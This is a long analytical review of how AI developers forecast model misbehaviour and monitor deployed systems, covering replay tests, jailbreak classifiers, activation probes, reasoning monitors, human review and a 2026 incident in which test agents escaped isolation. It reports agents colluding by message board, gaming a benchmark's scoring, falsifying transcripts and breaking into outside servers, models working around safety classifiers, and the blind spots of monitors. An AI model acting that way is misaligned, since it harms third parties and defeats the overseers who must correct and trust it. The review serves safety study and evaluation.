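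They also tried fitting a bell curve to transformed versions of all the scores. It underestimated the worst prompt's score 72% of the time. Its forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given danger level were typically wrong by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000, compared with six or seven for the main method. Certificates like Levy and Perl's could have the same problem, because they also rely on a bell curve.

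A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for some decisions. If it puts the worst prompt's chance of success at 1 in 60, the developer has a problem whether the truth is 1 in 6 or 1 in 600. But the method assumes that prompts in use come from the same mix as those in the test, and real attackers change their prompts after seeing what fails. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the mix differs, but they suggest running the forecast continuously on live traffic, which would reduce this problem and turn the test into a kind of runtime monitor.

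### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI takes test prompts from real use, an approach it began to describe in December 2025. Williams and colleagues remove identifying details from users' conversations with the current model, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind serves as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers repeat the check on its real conversations.

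Their main trial was on GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. They updated the forecasts after the release because they had improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows six of the 20 rates, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
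| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating things its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do sums while pretending to have searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast that its rate would fall by more than 80%, but it tripled. A certifier who multiplied every forecast by ten would still have underestimated the rate.

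OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also compared the replays with OpenAI's usual tests for banned content, which use real prompts chosen for their difficulty. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of banned content had changed by at least half between one model and the next. The replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, the replays were right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. This is good evidence that a test can be useful for finding failures but a poor guide to how common they are.

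The replays did less well against a much simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. That comparison favours the replays, though, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates change, and nobody knows in advance which rates will.

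The larger errors may be fixable, because they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real systems, and less from changes in what users asked. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates should have matched those in real use, but some were far off. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Independent auditors don't normally have access to users' private conversations with a developer's models. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. An auditor could use public conversations for a rough check on a developer's figures, but running the replays inside the company would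 give a much better check.

### Making the simulation convincing

Tests that replay real conversations are also hard for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations, but it recognised the scheming tests 99.99% of the time. If a model with these classification rates misbehaved in 1% of the tasks it took to be real and never when it suspected a test, it would misbehave about once in 106 tasks in use. It would misbehave almost exactly as often in replays, but only once in a million scheming tests.

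Some researchers get a similar effect by writing more realistic tests. Ivanov reports making a set of tests for scheming, called LURE, that were indistinguishable from real use. Ivanov adds that it would be acceptable for models to suspect a test during real work too, as long as they can't tell tests from real work.

Agents are harder to simulate than chats because they act on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. A developer can't safely test a new agent on the real systems, since it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead use another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They give it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge then had to pick the real run from a pair. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the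 time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Later results were a little less convincing. In OpenAI's simulation of Astra doing coding work for its staff, the judge chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The rate was only 0.76% in the original work, but several models did that work, so part of the gap may come from Astra itself.

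Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated tasks, against 73 for Sol, or 53% fewer. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra had 57% fewer flags. So the test awareness that Astra expressed doesn't explain its better behaviour, though awareness that didn't appear in its written reasoning still could.

A forecast also has to affect what the developer does. In the same kind of simulation, run before its release, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, for example by getting around restrictions. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that the absolute number of cases was low, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Certification with a maximum rate of such cases, fixed in advance, would have replaced OpenAI's judgement with a pass or a fail.

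### Failures missing from the list

These studies forecast rates only for behaviours that somebody had already named and written a check for. Williams and colleagues also searched for new kinds of misbehaviour. They ran an automated audit of the simulated conversations only in hindsight, but it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. Calculator hacking is the only new kind they know of from the period they studied, so it is the only evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

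For GPT-5.4, a similar audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assume that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times, which lets them rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. At 100 million replies a day, a kind just below that limit would still occur nearly 3,000 times a day.

A bigger sample of old conversations wouldn't help with failures that depend on something new. If last month's email agent had no access to the payroll system, replaying its work can't show what its successor would do with that access. OpenAI had this problem with a model trained to work for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed during limited use by OpenAI staff in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access,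 built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

Anthropic also learned about some failures by monitoring its staff's use of a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the monitors detected the model working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, so even 10,000 realistic tests could easily have missed them.

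In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) looks for unknown failures in users' replies, because an annoyed or confused reply can show that a model has done something wrong. This could work well for mistakes that users notice, but not for a leaked payroll file that nobody at the company knows about. If nobody had thought to check for leaks, the developer could correctly predict all 20 rates on its list and still have no estimate of how often leaks happen.

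## How well monitors and human reviewers catch failures

A monitor can catch failures that testing missed, because it checks the real request, email or robot movement. Catch rates vary widely between kinds of monitor, and often more between kinds of input to the same monitor.

### Classifiers that read questions and answers

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate language models, to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic built the first version. The team began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many examples of allowed and disallowed content, and the team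 trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's message. The other scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can cut off an answer partway through.

In automated tests, Claude refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) when guarded by classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also raised the share of real traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

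The team also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, which refused many more harmless requests. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but nobody got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the response. A bug bounty programme did produce one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

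The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the question. This took 50% more compute, so a first check that uses less compute was added, and it sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the normal detail.

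| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is very large. If the earlier design added 23.7% to computing costs, the final one adds less than 1%.

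There is weaker evidence that the final system is also harder to break. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier design's rate. This is stronger evidence, although the questions and the attackers' rewards changed between designs. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

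Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. The 0.05% covers everything the newer system would have refused in a month of real traffic, harmful or not, so the false alarm rate can't be higher.

A classifier can reduce harm even when an attack gets past it, because the attack can also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one kind of attack and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

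### Probes that read a model's activations

The first check in Anthropic's final system is a probe, which adds very little computation because it uses activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Probes also make somewhat different mistakes from separate classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks than either did alone. Redundant safeguards are most useful when they fail on different inputs, so adding a probe to a classifier has an advantage over adding a second classifier.

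Google DeepMind has built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed the probes that Google runs in its Gemini products, but the paper's error rates come from test sets, not live use. The table compares the probe selected in the paper with a simple one that averages its scores over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, used as a monitor.

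| | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Conversations of several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | |
| Short coding requests | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |

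The averaging probe misses almost everything on very long prompts, because one harmful request barely affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. It looks usable when tested only on short prompts. The selected probe avoids this dilution by scoring short stretches of text and keeping the highest score. Training a probe on long prompts also works, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

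These rates also depend on how the errors are weighted. When setting thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A bank or a weapons laboratory might weight the two differently and get quite different rates from the same probe. The researchers also say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

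A newer probe, from Reflection AI, keeps a running summary of the session, so its score for each token also reflects what came before. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested it on agents' sessions divided into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the text. Both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, but the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the test.

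The same probe at the same threshold flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, about a tenth of the rate above. Its false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on how much of a company's harmless work looks like hacking. Its lead over Kimi K3 also doesn't hold in every setting. On single requests, the probe detected 78.7% of harmful ones and flagged 5.73% of harmless ones, compared with 75.5% and 2.93% for Kimi K3.

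The 93.1% figure probably overstates the monitor's performance somewhat. An AI judge decided which chunks were harmful, and the researchers left out those it couldn't firmly classify. These are presumably among the hardest cases for a monitor too.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past the model's own safeguards. The overall attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted flagged attacks as blocked, but for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour in the test, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker had also never faced the probe, so it could not have adapted to it.

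Running the probe on the graphics processors that serve the model reduced output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With an extra processor for the probe, output fell by only 0.6%, but using five processors instead of four reduced output per processor by about 20%.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A monitor can also read a model's chain of thought, and might detect a plan before the agent carries it out. This takes far more compute than a probe, because a second language model has to process everything the first one writes.

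Researchers often use a single score to measure how well a monitor works. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which takes the score from 2025 work by Guan and colleagues, defines it as the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero, while one that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases scores 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89.

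But a monitor that catches 99% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases also scores 0.89. It would raise ten times as many false alarms, making it much less practical when misbehaviour is rare. Operators therefore need to know both rates as well as the combined score.

Monitoring of reasoning can fail because the model leaves out its real reasons or because the monitor misses what the model did write, as *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) points out. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, break the problem down further, into five conditions:

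1. The model writes out its reasoning, and has to do so to solve complex problems.
2. People can read what it writes.
3. The written reasoning matches the computation that led to the action.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour that shows up in the reasoning.
5. Reading the reasoning reveals more than the actions alone would.

The first condition is less secure in the newest models. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos-class models. Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though it says the reasoning is still legible and informative.

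OpenAI released Astra anyway, and Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. They want developers to publish a measurement for each condition. Each of the five measurements has been published by at least one of the three companies, but no company publishes all five.

Training can weaken the third condition. If developers penalise a model for writing certain things in its reasoning, it may learn to hide its intentions and carry on with the behaviour. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, which developers could mistake for an improvement.

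How much a model's reasoning reveals also depends on the task. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites the benchmark MonitorBench, where monitoring worked worse when a planted hint mainly changed the final answer than when a planted condition shaped the steps leading to it. A likely reason is that a model can adopt a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. In another study the paper cites, the benefit of reading the reasoning varied substantially with the strength of the monitoring model and with whether it could see the original prompt. A detection rate measured with one monitor may therefore not apply to a weaker one, or to one that can't see the prompt.

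A good score doesn't prove that a model's text contains all its important reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares DiffusionGemma, which refines whole blocks of text at a time, with a related model. The two scored about equally well, but the researchers still suspect that DiffusionGemma sometimes reasons in ways its text doesn't show. Readability tests have a similar limit. The one in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, but doesn't cover models that try to hide it.

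### Checking actions before they run

A monitor that reviews an agent's actions doesn't have to rely on what the agent says about itself. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works this way. It has a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate.

Some harm comes from a series of actions that each look acceptable. After problems with a model trained to work for long periods, OpenAI decided that checking whether each action is allowed wasn't enough. It now also monitors what outcome the whole sequence is working towards.

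Robots raise a related problem because a permitted movement can become dangerous while it is under way. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a control system in 1,000 simulated trials. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started, but detected only 61.3% of violations that arose during execution. Rival systems that checked actions only beforehand intercepted unauthorised actions just as well, but detected none of the later violations.

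Laboratory robots pose a further difficulty because safety rules are written for people. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each rule into a record that software can check. The record states the type of hazard, the substances, the actions covered, the condition to check, the severity and the response. To enforce a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the chemical in bleach, the monitor checks what the destination container already holds whenever the robot proposes to pour, transfer or mix. It blocks the action if the two chemicals would meet.

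In LabGuard's main result, unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%. The 39.5% baseline is for a robot with monitors built from rules that an untuned language model had translated, not for an unguarded robot, so the comparison shows the benefit of better translation. LabGuard's own safety layer also counted the unsafe events, so the figures exclude any hazards it didn't recognise.

A separate test with 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios is more informative. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe ones, or 59%. Monitors built from correctly translated rules caught 54, so translation errors explain about 13 of LabGuard's misses. The other 16 involved hazards that no existing type of monitor covered, such as reactions that release heat. LabGuard also raised false alarms in seven of the safe scenarios, or about 23%.

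Yang and colleagues compared guarded and unguarded robots in a simulated pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, with an independent check of the outcomes. With guards, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run, and the share of successful runs rose from 10% to 40%. A real laboratory would add noisy sensors and calibration errors, so the monitors would probably do worse there.

### What human reviewers miss

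A person who approves each action can use knowledge that no monitor has, such as whether the finance director asked for the payroll file. But people are poor at watching for rare failures. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they no longer practise.

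People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched images for target objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

People also tend to trust an automated aid over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants with a usually reliable aid monitored less well than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and sometimes followed its bad advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

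These experiments predate today's AI agents, and reading a proposed command differs from searching an image, so the exact rates shouldn't carry over. But the same pressures apply to someone who approves an agent's actions all day.

Too many alarms or requests can make people worse at catching failures. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes engineers who begin to ignore or disable monitoring after frequent false alerts. Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission requests, which could be a sign of similar fatigue, but most requests are presumably harmless, so attentive users would also approve most of them. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. To find out whether users are paying attention, an operator needs to know how often they approve requests they should refuse.

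Manheim and Homewood warn that some companies add a person to an automated process merely to tick a box, without giving that person a real way to exercise judgement. They want anyone who relies on human approval to make a substantive argument that it works in that particular system. The reviewer has to understand the action, have enough time to consider it and be free to refuse.

Time is the easiest of these to check. If the email agent asks for approval 300 times a day and an employee can spend half an hour on the requests, each one gets six seconds, barely enough to read the recipient's name. If the agent asks only before sending an attachment outside the company, ten times a day, the employee has three minutes for each request and can phone a colleague about a strange one. The second arrangement probably gives much better protection against a payroll leak.

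Which actions people review also matters. Suppose a monitor flags 83% of harmful actions, and a person recognises 70% of the harmful actions they review. If the person reviews only flagged actions and can release them, the company stops about 58% of harmful actions (0.83 × 0.7). This review reduces false alarms but can't catch anything the monitor missed. If the monitor blocks everything it flags and the person reviews the rest, the company stops about 95% (0.83 + 0.17 × 0.7). But the 70% would probably fall, because the person then has to read a huge number of harmless actions and may assume that anything the monitor let through is safe.

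### When the monitored model changes

Every detection rate for a monitor comes from an earlier test, in which researchers collected attacks and failures, ran the monitor on them and counted what it caught. Later inputs may differ from that sample, so a certificate that relies on the monitor has the same weakness as one that relies on tests of the agent. The averaging probe's 99% miss rate on long prompts is an extreme example of this weakness.

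A monitor can also get worse without any change to its own code. A probe is trained to recognize harmful requests from one model's activations, and updating the model can change those activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in 12 ways and retested the unchanged probes. The study measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful input higher than a random harmless one. After fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money, AUC fell that much in only 1% to 3% of cases.

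Some probes were much more fragile than others. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had such a drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for requests the model should refuse.

A monitor can stop working as intended after a model update even if its AUC stays stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases. In one other case it at least halved, which made the monitor more permissive than its operator intended. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would take a company with a million harmless prompts a day from about 10,000 daily false alarms to about 151,000.

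AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 11 affected cases. AUC measures only how often harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order of the prompts and the AUC stay the same, but many more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

In Duan's most encouraging result, mapping the updated model's activations back onto the old ones repaired all 111 probes that needed it in one set of tests, without any new labelled examples. But Duan measured success by AUC, and Shire and Kim found that similar repairs preserved AUC but often left the false alarm rate far from its target. An operator who repairs a probe this way still needs to reset the threshold.

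An operator can reset a monitor's threshold with little effort after the model is updated, by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This restored the false alarm rate in all nine cases that Shire and Kim examined in their first phase. The stored prompts need protection, because someone who could tamper with even a small share of them could almost disable the monitor.

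A classifier that reads text doesn't depend on the model's activations, so an update can't break it in the same way. Its detection rate can still change if the new model writes differently or fails in new ways. Researchers have paid relatively little attention to such changes. Of the 262 papers on validating AI agents that *Beyond Component Testing* reviewed, only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time.

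### Rechecking a monitor with planted cases

Harmful prompts are needed to test whether a monitor still catches them after a model update, though harmless prompts can reveal a change in its false alarm rate. Shire and Kim describe a "canary" check, which runs a stored set of labelled harmful prompts through the updated model. They simulated an update designed to weaken a probe for one type of harm. A check based on AUC and another that estimated the false alarm rate from stored harmless prompts both sometimes missed the damage. The canary check found it each time, although Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing those results.

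An operator can extend the idea to daily use by planting test cases among real work. For the email agent, the security team could create a fake payroll file, have a test copy of the agent try to send it to an outside address that the company owns, and record whether the monitor stops it. Because the file is fake, nothing real leaks if the monitor fails. The team can send the same cases to human reviewers, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. This measures whether reviewers are paying attention, and may also help them stay attentive by making harmful cases less rare.

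Planted cases have to look like real ones, or the monitor and the reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. The team also needs enough of them to measure the detection rate precisely. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted cases, its true detection rate on such cases could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. At five planted cases a day, the team would probably notice a fall from 90% to 50% within two days, but it would need about 250 cases, or seven weeks, to reliably detect a fall from 90% to 85%. By then the developer may have updated the model again.

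## Incidents and inspections at AI companies

A monitor with a good detection rate prevents harm only if it covers the system that misbehaves and somebody acts on its alarms. OpenAI had gaps in both coverage and response in the summer of 2026. Models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

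### Warnings from May to July

The test, ExploitGym, gives each AI agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to build a working attack. Developers run tests like this before releasing a model to find out how much damage it could do, so OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from building attacks. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But they all got software from one shared internal service, which they used to leave each other messages and to get out of the test environment.

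METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't intend to release, and that the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

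The main dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
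| July 5 | A second alert came after agents overloaded the shared service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed | |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet by a new route | None recorded |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None recorded |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
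| July 19 | Agents spread through OpenAI's research systems and set off another alert | Staff investigated and began to stop the tests |
| July 20 | Stolen passwords linked the agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible for the attack. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

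The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts and disqualify them. It didn't, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

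OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. METR examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that about 60% were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, while 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. These percentages are rough because an AI system sorted the agents and METR had no time to check the results carefully.

### Before any certificate could apply

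The break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing, so no release certificate could have prevented it. The main model would never have needed a certificate. A certificate for GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably have covered the public product with its safeguards on, but the copies in the test ran without them.

The test also created much of the danger, because testers have to remove some of a model's restraints and give it hard targets to find out how much damage it can do. If the isolation then fails, they have released a model that is more dangerous than it would be in normal use.

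But runtime control failed too. OpenAI had monitors that raised alarms, staff who could stop the test, and two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in May, and the June responders had learned of the message board. The leaders in charge of incident response in early July didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered, so they treated the second alert as a security flaw and fixed it within two days. The agents still had impossible tasks, plenty of time and a habit of working together, and they found another way out within a day of the restart.

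OpenAI doesn't explain why its on-call staff let the June run continue. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company's report contains no reasoning from any employee. The omission is serious because this decision may have been the best chance to prevent the break-in. The staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

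Hugging Face stopped the attack by locking the agents out on July 13. Many of the agents had already shut down together early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't establish. OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened, but took longer to find every copy of the model. By July 23, staff reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29.

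### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity, and that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR didn't test either claim in its investigation, though it collected evidence that helps to judge them. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

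METR thinks the classifiers that OpenAI had turned off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. However, these classifiers detect hacking, which was the assigned task. If they had blocked it, OpenAI couldn't have measured the models' abilities. If they had only raised alarms, they would have flagged agents that were following instructions as well as those that were breaking out. METR is probably right about the classifiers, but its claim is little help in deciding how to run such a test safely.

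OpenAI's other product safeguards look more useful here. Its public coding agent is instructed to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, adding these instructions and the product's usual software cut attacks on outside infrastructure by more than 99%. Testers could probably use such instructions without spoiling the results, because a model can obey them and still attack its assigned target. OpenAI also tried having a second model review risky actions before they are carried out, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined.

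The claim about monitoring reasoning matters most, because a monitor that only reads doesn't interfere with a test. METR's evidence makes this claim fairly credible. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They tried to falsify the records of their actions but not of their reasoning, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

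The number of agents would also have helped a monitor. More than 50 of them were posting on the main message board within hours of its start, over two days before the break-in. If its misses were independent, a monitor with a 10% chance of catching each agent would have had a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of the 50. The misses wouldn't have been independent, since most of the agents ran the same model and wrote in similar ways, but the monitor would still have had many chances. A single agent working quietly would be much harder to catch.

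OpenAI improved its ability to detect this kind of behaviour after the incident, so the monitor's designers may have known what to look for. A fairer test would use a kind of incident they hadn't studied. OpenAI also doesn't give the monitor's false alarm rate. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and milder forms of cheating are common, so a sensitive monitor could have buried the important alarm among many others.

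METR found falsified records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%). An agent would appear to run one command while running another, or would change the output shown in the transcript. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials of the technique, and setting it up left visible traces, but METR can't rule out having missed subtler cases.

METR's own difficulties also suggest how a monitor might fail. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A monitor built on a similar model could make the same mistake, although raising an alarm is easier than writing an accurate history.

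Even if staff had been paged on time, someone would still have had to stop the test. OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the agents continue. The evidence therefore supports the claim that staff would have received a clearer warning, but not that they would have acted on it.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

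Under the new rule, a run stops unless staff can show that nothing is wrong, whereas the June run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The rule would probably have stopped that run if the alert had counted as severe enough, because the responders confirmed that agents were scanning the network.

There would also have been enough time, since the notification and the decision are allowed half an hour each and OpenAI says its monitor would have given more than a day's warning. The rule helps less against an agent that can do irreversible damage within minutes.

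A rule that pauses experiments when staff cannot conclusively clear a severe alert in time is more disruptive when false alarms are common. Suppose OpenAI's monitors send 20 severe alerts a week and staff can clear 15 in time. Staff would then pause five experiments a week, some of them probably harmless and expensive to interrupt. Researchers would have good reason to push for a less sensitive monitor or a looser reading of "conclusively". To judge whether the rule works, an outsider would need to know how many alerts led to a pause and how many staff dismissed.

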